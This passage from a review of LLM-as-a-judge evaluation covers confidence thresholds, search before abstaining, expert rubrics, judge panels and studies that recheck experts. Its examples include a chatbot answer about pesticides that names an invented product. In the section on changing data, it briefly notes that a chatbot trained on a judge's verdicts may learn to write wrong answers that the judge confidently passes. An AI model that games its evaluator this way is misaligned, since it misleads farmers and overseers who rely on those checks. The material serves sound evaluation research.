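The judge was confident in all 48 of the remaining wrong verdicts, so nobody checks them again. Verdicts that miss a false fact are likely to be among them. If the judge treats Tarlovex 200 as a real weedkiller, this mistake doesn't lower its confidence, and the recommendation never reaches an agronomist. Lowering α would remove some of these errors, but it would also send many more correct verdicts to people.

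Xu measured this for conflicting evidence with a panel of three older judges. When the panel took a side on a claim labelled "conflicting", its average confidence was 0.90, compared with 0.93 when it correctly took a side on other claims. Of the 28 errors, 24 had a confidence above 0.85, and the panel rejected the claim about masks with a confidence of 0.96. No threshold Xu tested removed these errors without also removing many correct verdicts.

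The selective-judging experiments did not count invented products or laws separately, so it is unclear how many would pass the threshold. The Polish medical exams showed that agreement among several judges is not a reliable safeguard either. Selective judging should work better for missing context and borderline criteria, as long as the judge's confidence falls when it has to guess.

### Finding a usable confidence score

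The guarantee can use any confidence score, but with a poor one the developer has to pass most items to people. The most obvious score is the probability the model assigns to its verdict. This can fail because a judge that must answer with its first word may be choosing an answer by its position, while one that reasons first has usually settled on a verdict before writing it. When Xu read these probabilities from gpt-oss-120b after it had reasoned, the lowest of 279 was 0.99998, so they could not separate sure verdicts from unsure ones.

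A judge's probabilities can still be informative in other set-ups. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested how often irrelevant cues in the prompt changed a judge's verdict. Each additional 0.1 in the judge's confidence margin roughly halved the odds of a change. A wide margin therefore suggests a stable verdict, though a stable verdict can still be wrong.

*Trust or Escalate* uses simulated annotators to measure a judge's confidence. The developer takes five example judgments from each of five people and runs the judge five times, each time with one person's examples in the prompt. The developer then averages each answer's probability across the five runs, and the highest average is the confidence score. If different people's examples lead the judge to different answers, the score falls.

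Jin and colleagues paired verdicts that matched the human label with verdicts that did not, and found that even this score was often higher for the wrong verdict. Guessing would give the wrong verdict the higher score in 50% of pairs. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this happened with Llama 3 70B in 40% of pairs using raw probabilities and 38% using simulated annotators.

Their alternative is to train a small neural network to produce the score. The network sees how the judge's probabilities change with different sets of examples, and learns to give matching verdicts a higher score than mismatching ones by at least a margin γ. For a pair with scores C(match) and C(mismatch), there is an error whenever

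C(match) < C(mismatch) + γ

A wide margin separates the two groups more clearly but is hard to achieve when human labels are noisy, so the procedure adjusts γ during training. This reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs for Llama 3 70B to 28%.

Jin and colleagues then tested whether the different scores kept agreement with human labels at 85% or more. They repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data and set δ to 0.1, so the guarantee should have held in at least 90% of runs. The simplest method took GPT-4's confidence at face value and kept every verdict where it was at least 0.85. The other two methods used a series of three judges, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-OSS-120B.

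| Dataset | GPT-4's confidence at face value | Simulated annotators | Trained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (instructions) | 0% of runs | 91% | 95% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harm) | 0% | 47% | 52% |
| Chatbot Arena (conversations) | 36% | 90% | 93% |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 32% | 74% | 79% |

Using the model's confidence without adjustment never worked on two of the four datasets. Most of the improvement came from setting the threshold on labelled data, and the trained score added only a few points. It also missed the 90% mark on HH-RLHF and TL;DR, and on all four datasets when the series started with a weaker judge.

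Jin and colleagues blame such failures on confidence scores that don't rise steadily with human agreement. Measurement error may also explain part of the shortfall, because a judge with a true agreement rate just above 85% will sometimes score just below it on a finite test set. But it can't explain every failure, since the same three judges never reached the target on HH-RLHF with raw probabilities.

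The trained score requires a lot of data and computation. It needed about 3,000 additional examples per dataset, which people must have labelled for the network to learn which verdicts match. By the paper's definition, it also requires running the judge with every combination of each person's five examples, or 155 runs per item, compared with five for simulated annotators.

### Searching before abstaining

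When a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact, a web search may settle the case without a person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds this search between the first verdict and abstention. If the judge's uncertainty is below a first threshold, its verdict stands. Otherwise the system searches for the question, adds the results to the prompt and runs the judge again. The second verdict stands if its uncertainty is below a second threshold; otherwise the judge abstains.

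The developer sets both thresholds together on labelled items, counting errors among all accepted verdicts, whether or not they followed a search. If search results often make the judge confident in a wrong verdict, those errors raise the count and the developer sets a stricter second threshold.

Badshah and colleagues tested four small judges on short factual questions. They report that the method kept errors at the target rate and accepted substantially more verdicts than a judge that never searched or always searched. With a tolerated error rate of 20%, the method accepted about 45% of Qwen3-14B's verdicts on trivia questions without a search.

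The proof covers a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but the method tries many pairs on the same labelled data and keeps the one that accepts the most verdicts. With so many attempts, one pair may look safe by luck. Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for this. The labels are another weak point, because they came from comparing answers with a reference by exact match, word overlap or another language model. The guarantee limits disagreement with those labels, including any that are wrong.

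Searching first also hints at why the judge was unsure. If its uncertainty disappears after it reads an official register, it probably lacked a fact. If it remains unsure with good sources, experts may disagree on the question too. One agronomist can settle whether a product is approved, but one agronomist's verdict on a borderline spraying date is only one opinion, so a developer would learn more there from several experts or from response sets.

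Many passed-on items may be of this kind, if low confidence goes with disagreement among experts as "unknown" answers did in the legal study.

### Averages, changing data and expert time

The guarantee applies to the average over all kept verdicts, so the error rate in one subgroup can be much higher. Suppose 500 of the 600 kept verdicts concern fertiliser, with 20 errors, and 100 concern pesticides, with 28 errors. The overall error rate is still 8%, but it is 4% for fertiliser and 28% for pesticides. A developer who needs to limit the error rate for pesticide advice has to set a separate threshold using labelled pesticide answers.

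It also holds only for new items that resemble the labelled ones. A threshold set on questions from spring may fail in October, when farmers ask about different work. A new version of the chatbot could make more convincing mistakes. If the developer trains the chatbot on the judge's verdicts, the chatbot may learn to write wrong answers that the judge confidently passes.

Xu ran gpt-oss-120b as a judge with the same prompt through two hosting services and got different verdicts on 22% of 279 claims. A developer who switches services should recheck the threshold on labelled items.

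Selective judging also leaves work for experts. When Jin and colleagues tested the trained score with a target of 85% agreement, the judges in the table gave no verdict on 44% to 63% of items. A developer might want a stricter target for specialist advice and would then have to pass more items to experts. Doctors in the study of Cochrane reviews needed six minutes to check one medical fact. If each answer took as long, the 400 answers in the worked example would take an expert 40 hours.

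Neither Jin and colleagues nor Badshah and colleagues gave the leftover items to people. Both teams counted these items as abstentions, so their results show how accurate the kept verdicts are but not how accurate the whole system would be. The worked example's total of 952 correct verdicts assumes that the agronomists judge all 400 passed-on answers correctly, but experts are most likely to disagree on these answers.

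## Trials of rubrics, worked examples and panels of judges

Passing cases to experts takes up their time, so developers also try to improve the judge's own verdicts. They can give it more specific criteria, add graded examples to its prompt, train it on expert grades or combine several judges. These changes help only if the judge already has the facts it needs, such as the current month or the contents of a product register, or if an expert writes those facts into the instructions.

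### Yes/no criteria written by experts

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 legal and financial tasks from 182 professionals. For each task, an expert wrote 10 to 30 yes/no criteria and gave each a weight between −10 and 10. One task asks how to keep a liquidity ratio above the regulatory minimum during a market shock. One of its criteria, worth 10 points, states the ratio's formula and requires the answer to define the ratio correctly. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

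The judge checks each criterion separately, and the answer's score is

score = sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of all positive weights

To choose a judge, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three LLM judges grade answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. Macro F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".

| Grader | Macro F1 with experts | Kappa with experts |
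|---|---|---|
| The other expert | 0.813 | 0.589 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.802 | 0.605 |
| o4 Mini | 0.801 | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.765 | 0.535 |

Two of the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But a kappa of 0.59 is only moderate, even though the guidelines called for criteria that most readers would agree on. In *MKA*, where the criteria contain values that a judge can look up in a file, the judge and experts agreed with a kappa of 0.91. Criteria for legal and financial advice are probably more open to interpretation.

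HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, works in a similar way, and GPT-4.1 checks its roughly 48,000 criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.71 for GPT-4.1 and of 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians, depending on the theme. It argues that disagreement among physicians limits the score, since no grader can match two physicians who contradict each other.

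Disagreement among physicians may not fully explain why graders disagree with them. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, includes a check on 52 of the English cases. The graders' F1 with the physicians was 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 among the physicians themselves. A gap of five or six points on so few cases is weak evidence, but it suggests that graders still agree with physicians slightly less than physicians agree with one another. The Japanese physicians also disagreed often, with pairs giving the same verdict on 75.6% of criteria (a kappa of 0.51).

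Small criteria raise agreement partly because an overall grade mixes several judgments, and two raters who notice the same faults may weigh them differently. The expert who writes a rubric sets the weights in advance and supplies some of the knowledge, so a judge that doesn't know the formula for the liquidity ratio can compare the answer with the formula in the criterion. The best direct evidence is Fox and colleagues' experiment on clinical notes, in which separate verdicts on listed facts worked much better than one overall score with the same list.

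Some criteria are much easier to apply than others. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared judges with a human consensus on chatbot responses to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.97 for "No Referral", which is easy to verify, but 0.34 for "Embellishes", which is a matter of degree. *Artificial Authority*, a review of health studies, also concludes that judges come close to clinicians when the criteria describe observable properties. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge and physicians sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into the same four categories and agreed on 93.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.85.

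A good rubric can also address missing context and forced choice. The agronomist can write the month into a criterion, such as requiring the answer to advise against spraying in October. Another criterion can require the answer to tell the farmer to check the growth stage, which a judge can verify even though the chatbot's answer doesn't show whether the wheat is old enough to spray. PRBench has a category of criteria for handling uncertainty, which reward stating assumptions or asking for missing facts.

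### Errors that no criterion covers

Suppose an agronomist writes three criteria for the question about weeds in winter wheat. The answer should tell the farmer to check the growth stage (8 points), explain how to avoid spray drift (7) and say to follow the dose on the label (5). An answer that does all three scores 20 out of 20 even if it recommends Tarlovex 200. The agronomist could not have written a criterion against Tarlovex 200, because the chatbot invented the product in its answer.

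A general criterion, "recommends a product not approved for wheat", with a weight of −10, would halve the score only if the judge could tell that the product was not approved. PRBench requires each criterion to contain all the information needed for grading. To follow that rule, the agronomist would have to list the approved products in the criterion, which would turn it into a reference.

The rubric for clinical second opinions in *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) includes a general rule about invented facts. An opinion gets zero for factual accuracy if it contains a clinically important invented fact, such as a test result that is not in the case description. If the diagnosis or treatment plan relies on the invented fact, the score for that part is capped too, so good reasoning and formatting cannot make up for it. The judge receives the case description, so it can check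 claims about the patient, but the rule offers less protection against false claims about medicine in general.

Choosing the criteria for a rubric requires expert judgment. When a second expert reviewed the PRBench criteria, the two experts agreed on the validity of 93.9% of them. The reviewers checked whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, but that does not show that another expert would have chosen the same criteria or weights. Two lawyers who disagree about what a good answer must contain could still give almost identical grades if both used a rubric that one of them had written. High agreement between experts using the same rubric therefore does not reflect some of their disagreement.

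### Where judges agree and where they don't

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges agree more on single qualities than on overall verdicts. Its 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, detail and factual accuracy. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home workout plans was better, but all 19 rated the same plan more specific.

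Even when two judges preferred different answers overall, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two judges with a strong position bias, and all comparisons in which a judge was undecided or changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. With all 21 judges, agreement was 83.6%. Much of the disagreement over winners therefore seems to come from judges giving the attributes different weights, which a rubric with fixed weights can remove.

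The judges agreed less about facts than the average suggests. When two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on harmfulness in 91.5% of comparisons, but on the correctness of the final answer in only 66.0% and on factual accuracy in only 64.2%, where coin tosses would give 50%. If one answer in each pair is more accurate, one of the two judges must be wrong whenever they disagree. The 35.8% disagreement rate then implies an average error rate of at least 17.9%, and more if both judges are sometimes wrong. These pairs are harder than usual because the judges disagreed about them overall, but the result suggests that a separate criterion for factual accuracy does not make a judge good at checking facts.

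Agreement on hallucination rate, a related attribute, was much higher, at 89.2%. The judges may have given definite verdicts on hallucination only in clear cases, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether they did.

### Worked examples and detailed rules

Adding worked examples to a prompt can make a judge better at telling good answers from bad ones, or it can just make the judge stricter. Suppose a judge fails 40% of bad answers and 10% of good ones without examples, and 60% of bad answers and 30% of good ones with them. It catches more bad answers with the examples, but the difference between the two rates, Youden's J, is still 30 points, so the judge has become stricter without getting better at telling good answers from bad ones.

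Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested worked examples and detailed rules with six open models on German hospital texts in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*. In one task, the judges looked for errors in letters to cancer patients. Worked examples raised the share of errors found by 16.7 percentage points for one Qwen model and lowered it by 14.8 points for another. Detailed rules raised the share by 7 to 10 points for four models and lowered it by about 10 points for MedGemma, a model with medical training.

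With detailed rules, Qwen3-235B found 90% of the major and critical errors, more than any other judge, partly because it flagged errors more readily. But its chance-corrected agreement with the experts was the lowest, at 0.52 compared with a median of about 0.84, which Pakull and colleagues attribute to false alarms. A version of the same model that reasons before answering raised fewer false alarms but found only 62% of the errors.

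When the judges scored summaries on a scale, detailed rules moved all six models' scores further from the experts', while examples moved three models' scores significantly closer. Pakull and colleagues suggest that rules override a model's existing interpretation of a word such as "accurate", while examples refine it. They did not test this explanation. No type of prompt improved any model's grading in all three formats, so a developer has to test each combination of judge, prompt and task.

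Worked examples did not solve the problem of forced choice either. In comparisons of discharge summaries, the experts called 8% of pairs a tie. Pakull and colleagues selected a judge for its good match with the experts, but with examples in its prompt, it never called a tie.

Other trials found little benefit. In Nguyen, Hu and colleagues' *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles about local culture, ten worked examples changed a judge's agreement with native speakers (kappa) by about 0.01 or less. DeLucia and colleagues found that, on incomplete medical answers, examples mostly made judges flag more answers of every kind. Telling a judge to act as an expert had no clear effect in the small nutrition and mental health study.

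### Training on grades

Cao and colleagues compared two ways to adapt a judge to a set of graded pairs. Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Reweighting leaves the model and its attribute verdicts alone, and learns only how much each attribute should count:

P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here d is the verdict on an attribute, w is its weight, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The table gives the percentage of new pairs on which the judge matched the reference label. The small training set had 256 labels from each of 17 data sources.

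| Judge | Unchanged | Reweighted, 256 labels | Fine-tuned, 256 labels | Reweighted, all labels | Fine-tuned, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 67.8 | 65.7 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9 | 70.2 | 64.8 | 72.0 | 68.5 |

Reweighting worked better than fine-tuning when there were few labels, as is usual when experts do the grading, but fine-tuning was better for three of the four judges when all the labels were used. For three of the judges, a rubric that named the six most important attributes without fixing their weights did worse than reweighting those six. For the fourth, the two methods were about equal.

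Reweighting can't fix a factual error that the judge missed. If the judge fails to detect that Tarlovex 200 doesn't exist, its verdict on accuracy is wrong, and giving accuracy more weight makes that error count for more. Fine-tuning could in principle teach a judge to check facts, but higher agreement with labels does not show that it has. These labels also came from general preference data and benchmarks, so the gains may differ with grades from agronomists or physicians.

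Training a judge on expert grades can also teach it mainly how generous the experts are, as the study by Buckley and colleagues suggested. Bokov and colleagues use an automated search to write a short instruction for each criterion, choosing the wording that brings the judge's scores closest to physicians' scores. A judge that scores everything half a point too high could move closer to the physicians just by becoming stricter. A test with known errors would show whether the judge had also become better at detecting them.

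### How a panel of judges votes

A developer can also combine the verdicts of several judges. Suppose three judges each pass 30% of bad answers and fail 10% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. The panel's error rates depend heavily on how many judges must fail an answer for the panel to fail it.

| The panel fails an answer if | Bad answers passed | Good answers failed |
|---|---|---|
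| any judge fails it | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| at least two judges fail it | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| all three judges fail it | 65.7% | 0.1% |

The first rule suits a developer who wants to block bad pesticide advice and has people to check the false alarms. The last rule suits a developer who wants hardly any false alarms and can accept missing a lot of bad advice. Only the majority rule reduces both false alarms and misses in this example.

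The gain depends on the assumption of independence. If three independent judges are each wrong on 10% of answers, the majority is wrong when exactly two or all three are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

So the majority is wrong on 2.8% of answers. If two thirds of each judge's errors are common to all three, the judges are all wrong on the same 6.7% of answers, and no vote can correct those. The remaining errors, if independent, add about 0.3 points, for a total of about 7.0%. A panel of a hundred such judges would still be wrong on 6.7% of answers.

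The benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues has 6,191 riddles from 62 communities, such as "Name of the German 9/11", which refers to November 9, not September 11. Native speakers and two LLM judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, graded models' answers. Each judge agreed with the native speakers as well as two native speakers agreed with each other (a kappa of about 0.8), but the two judges shared about two thirds of their errors.

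Both judges were lenient towards the strongest models. They jointly accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected and 6.9% of the rejected GPT-5.5 answers. They were also too strict with correct answers that differed from the reference. Each judge rejected 25 to 29% of these, compared with about 5% of answers that people had simply marked as correct.

Some of the shared errors may be mistakes by the human graders, since two correct judges would both be marked wrong if the human grade was wrong. The study also had only two judges, and three might share fewer errors. But seven judges passed the same invented terms in the Polish medical exams, which suggests that larger panels share errors too.

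Disagreement within a panel is itself useful. When the two judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, two native speakers disagreed 27% of the time, over eight times as often as when the judges agreed. Nguyen and colleagues left answers unscored if the judges gave different scores. A developer can treat a split panel as "unsure" and pass the answer to a person. This reduces the problem of forced choice even when voting doesn't improve accuracy.

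### Panels compared with single judges

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) grades answers to Swiss law exams with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, and takes the lowest of the three scores. This limits the effect of a judge that is generous or favours answers from its own model family. GPT-4o was the most generous of the judges examined more closely. Taking the lowest score can also help with false facts, because one judge that marks an answer down for an invented statute is enough to lower the grade.

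Fan and colleagues tested the panel on 50 answers that three legal experts had also scored. For each expert, they checked whether the panel's score or the expert's was closer to the average of the other two experts' scores. The panel was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. They conclude that the panel can replace human graders on these questions.

The test supports that conclusion for average scores but gives little evidence about specific errors. The experts differed from one another by almost two points out of ten on average, so a consistent judge could pass without being better at law. Some single models, including GPT-4o, also passed. Taking the lowest score works well when judges are too lenient, as most are. On a task where they are too strict, such as the 19-point diagnostic rubric in GRAND-ROUNDS, it would probably make the scores less accurate.

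In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues averaged the scores of several LLM judges to find poor news summaries, using ratings from developers of summarisation systems as the reference. A panel of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B had a slightly higher F1 on poor summaries than its best member. On factual consistency with the article, for example, the panel scored 0.72 and its best member 0.69. A panel of three weaker models did worse than its best member on coherence, with an F1 of 0.66 compared with 0.69. Panels of more than three judges brought little further benefit.

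Results in medicine are mixed. Williams and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Bokov and colleagues, compared five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. The best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining the judges improved agreement only a little. In the psychosis study, the majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, about the same as the best single judge (0.75) and higher than the other two (0.68 and 0.56). Pakull and colleagues found no measurable benefit from their panel.

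The best result for a panel comes from *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, where ten judges checked whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. For one summary system, the panel's kappa with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician, and was substantially higher than any single judge's. For a second system, the panel was only about two points ahead of a physician. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of models also agreed with expert panels better than other human panels did, though the human panels had rescored only 30 cases.

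One possible reason for the difference is the type of error. Judges don't need outside knowledge to check whether a summary contains a given fact, so many of their errors on that task are probably slips that other judges won't repeat. If they have to know whether a drug or statute exists, they may all lack the same knowledge. Differences between the studies could also explain it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* notes that panels are near the top of its agreement rates, but it compares studies with different tasks and different standards for agreement. For example, one judge in the review agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

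A panel can't supply missing context if all its members get the same prompt. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had four judges assess whether medical answers showed appropriate uncertainty when the question left out important facts. On the 50 items that clinicians also graded, all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and adding judges did not bring the verdicts closer to the clinicians'.

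### False alarms at MagicSchool

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that raised too many false alarms, whereas the judges in most of these studies missed errors. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses LLM judges to flag faulty output for its analysts. Each of its 21 judges looks for one kind of fault, such as false claims or unearned praise. A second model rechecked 140,000 flagged outputs and did not confirm 94% of them. On one day, an upgrade to a judge's underlying model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11%.

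False alarms can outnumber real faults when faults are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a serious fault, and a judge catches all of these but also flags 1% of the sound answers. Out of 100,000, it would flag 100 faulty answers and 999 sound ones.

The team made three changes. Many judges now run up to five times on the same output and flag it only if every run fails it. The team chose the best model for each judge separately. It also softened many rubrics, for example by telling the judge to pass borderline cases or to fail an output only if the fault dominates the output. The old rubric for unearned praise failed any response with three phrases of praise close together, even if the response also corrected the student's work.

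On 2,482 synthetic test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. Correct flags could increase because the team had also made some rubrics stricter about the most important faults.

The improvement is so large that the changes almost certainly helped, but the exact figures are less certain because the team chose its settings using the same 2,482 cases and reviewed the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand. Because the team changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much the repeated runs contributed. Repeated runs filter out only mistakes that vary from run to run.

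To check that the new judges still caught serious faults, the team wrote 570 outputs with obvious faults, between 12 and 79 per judge. The judges caught all of them. For a judge tested on only 12 outputs, a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

This test barely measures how well the judges detect subtle factual errors, because the team removed borderline cases from it. One wrong date or invented source in a lesson is much harder to spot than an obvious falsehood that the whole lesson is built around. Some of the models that helped write the faulty outputs also served as judges, which may have made the faults easier for them to recognise. The judge for factual accuracy caught every obvious case both before and after the changes, so the test could not show whether it got better or worse at finding less obvious ones.

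That judge now runs only once, on GPT-5.4, and assesses the response as a whole instead of failing it on any single checklist item. It used to flag about 48 of the 2,482 cases and now flags one. Most of the flags that disappeared were probably false alarms, but the team checked only flagged cases, so nobody knows how many false claims the judge missed. Many of MagicSchool's judges are also given only the output, without the user's question, so they would miss an error that depends on a date or place in the question.

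Rohlfs and colleagues say that requiring every run to fail an output would be wrong for a system that blocks harmful answers in real time. The same caution applies to pesticide advice, where a farmer can lose the crop because of a missed error. A developer who wants to use this method there should first test the softened judge on pairs of answers that differ only in a false product name.

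## Studies that recheck the experts

Most comparisons count the LLM judge as wrong whenever it disagrees with an expert. But experts also overlook errors, trust faulty references and disagree with each other. To find out whether the judge or the expert was wrong, researchers use adjudication, where another qualified person re-examines the disputed items, ideally without knowing which verdict came from the LLM.

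*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, used two LLM judges, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, to grade 3,000 responses. The judges disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252 without seeing either verdict, and did the same for 252 responses on which the judges had agreed.

The researcher sided with DeepSeek in about three out of five disputes. DeepSeek matched the researcher on 91.4% of all responses, which implies that the researcher also rejected about 5 or 6% of the verdicts on which the two judges agreed. Rechecking only the disputes would have missed these cases, which make up more than half of DeepSeek's mismatches with the researcher.

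### Medical errors that annotators missed

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers served as first-pass annotators, checking each answer section by section for factual errors. Of the 1,741 sections with claims that at least two people checked, the annotators disagreed on 402 and unanimously found an error in 6.

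GPT-5 then checked the same answers as an LLM judge. Sections went to adjudication for one of four reasons.

| Reason for adjudication | Sections |
|---|---|
| Annotators disagreed with each other | 402 |
| Only the LLM judge found an error | 389 |
| The chatbot had been told to insert an error, but nobody found one | 35 |
| Annotators found an error and the judge did not | 8 |
| Total | 834 |

Medical experts and fact-checkers both adjudicated all 834 sections, and the fact-checkers had to look for published evidence. The medical experts found an error in 692 sections, found none in 120, and split on 22. The fact-checkers found an error in 596, found none in 172, and split on 66.

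Most sections had only one adjudicator of each kind, which makes these splits look rarer than they were. Pairs of medical experts disagreed on 22 of the 114 sections they both saw (19%), and pairs of fact-checkers disagreed on 66 of 203 (33%).

The medical experts confirmed about 530 of the judge's 592 flags. They rejected only about 62, so they must have confirmed well over 300 of the 389 flags that only the judge had raised. They also confirmed about 173 errors that the judge had missed, so it could not have replaced the annotators.

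The table shows how each grader scored with the adjudicators' verdicts as the answer key. In each cell, the first number uses the medical experts' verdicts and the second uses the fact-checkers'.

| Grader | Errors found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Individual annotator | 21% / 20% | 87% / 75% |
| GPT-5, original run | 71% / 80% | 90% / 90% |
| GPT-5, new runs | 67% / 74% | 82% / 81% |
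| Gemini 3.5 Flash, new runs | 59% / 65% | 83% / 81% |

The original run has an unfair advantage, because its flags helped decide which sections the adjudicators saw. The new runs lacked this advantage and still found about three times as many errors as an annotator. Errors that nobody had flagged count only if they were in the 35 sections where the chatbot had been told to insert an error, because the adjudicators saw no other unflagged sections.

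The choice of answer key can greatly change how accurate a judge appears. When Cecil and Freedman used only the sections on which all annotators agreed, 2% of GPT-5's flags counted as correct. A developer using that answer key would have rejected a useful judge because of its apparent false alarms.

The medical professionals among the annotators found even fewer errors than the students and AI researchers did. One possible reason is that only the students and AI researchers had instructions to consult a source. The adjudicators also used a broader definition of an error than the annotators. They could count a false citation, while the annotators' guidelines said that checking references was not part of the task. About a fifth of the sections with confirmed errors had a comment about citations, so some of the missed errors were outside the annotators' task.

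Before seeing anyone's comments, the medical experts reported a major error in 35% of cases and a minor one in another 30%. After they read the comments from the annotators and the judge, the share of cases with a reported error rose from 65% to 85%. In 12% of cases the experts first said they needed to do more research, and they reported an error in nearly all of these after reading the comments. The comments may have supplied a fact the experts lacked, or simply sounded convincing. Researchers could test this by adding false objections and counting how many the experts accept.

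Cecil and Freedman also rechecked 124 sections from MedExpert, the dataset on which DeLucia and colleagues found judges close to guessing. Adjudicators confirmed 51 of the 65 errors that only GPT-5 had flagged, and 32 of the 59 that only the original annotators had flagged. One confirmed error concerned how much vaginal bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, and another, about the use of stirrups, was unlikely to harm anyone. The recheck covered factual errors, so it does not overturn DeLucia and colleagues' result on omissions. But clinicians who missed false statements may have missed omissions too, so some of the judges' apparent false alarms may have been correct.

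### A third opinion on citations

*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared how GPT-4o and assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in an AI-written answer. The assessors were trained in the task but were not specialists in the topics.

The assessors labeled 6,742 sentence-passage pairs without seeing GPT-4o's labels and agreed with them 56% of the time. They labeled another 4,165 pairs by reviewing GPT-4o's labels, which they could change, and agreed 72% of the time.

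Having assessors edit a model's labels can inflate agreement, because an undecided assessor may leave the label as it is. For example, an assessor who can't decide between "partial" and "no support" might pick "no support" when working alone, but has little reason to change the label if the screen already shows "partial". Agreement then rises even though neither the assessor nor the model has become more accurate.

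The results fit this explanation. The share of pairs that GPT-4o labelled "partial" and the assessor "no support" fell from 15.1% to 8.5%, but the share that GPT-4o labelled "full" and the assessor "no support" stayed at about 6%. The assessors still corrected what they saw as large mistakes but disputed small differences less often. Some of the 16-point rise may not be inflation, because the label may have led some assessors to notice support they would have overlooked, and the two groups of pairs covered different topics.

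An independent assessor then labelled 537 pairs from scratch, all of them cases where GPT-4o and the original assessor had disagreed.

| How the original assessor worked | Matched GPT-4o | Matched the original assessor | Matched neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Editing GPT-4o's label | 52% | 37% | 11% |

Assuming that the independent assessor was always right, and that GPT-4o and the original assessors were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4o labelled roughly 78% of the from-scratch pairs correctly and the original assessors 70%. People sometimes missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, or seem to have relied on what they remembered about the topic. GPT-4o treated "police" and "security specialists" as the same thing, and sometimes ignored the end of a sentence.

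Thakur and colleagues suggest that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people for this task. However, the independent assessor may have sided with GPT-4o partly because both were lenient. On the disputed pairs, the independent assessor chose "full support" half the time, while the original assessors chose "no support" 47% of the time. A stricter assessor might have sided with the original assessors more often. Nobody rechecked the independent assessor's judgments.

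### Faulty references and different readings

Experts can also be wrong because they follow a wrong reference answer. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models remember facts from long conversations. In one conversation, a woman named Melanie says she ran a charity race "last Saturday", but the reference answer gives Sunday. A model answered Saturday, and both human annotators marked it wrong. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked it correct and pointed out that the reference contradicted the conversation.

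Li and colleagues present this case as further evidence that the judge is reliable, but it is a single example that they selected. In general, the two annotators agreed with each other more (0.90) than with the judge (0.80 and 0.82). In this case, the judge could also check the conversation itself. A judge that rejected a reference because of its own outdated knowledge would look just as confident.

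In other disputes, neither side has made a mistake. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), two oncologists judged the proposed treatment in each of 50 invented lung cancer cases. They could call it supported, partially supported (reasonable, but in need of an oncologist's review) or unsupported, or say there was too little information. They chose the same label in 34 cases (kappa 0.55). They would probably agree more often on ordinary cases, because AI systems had disagreed on 30 of these 50.

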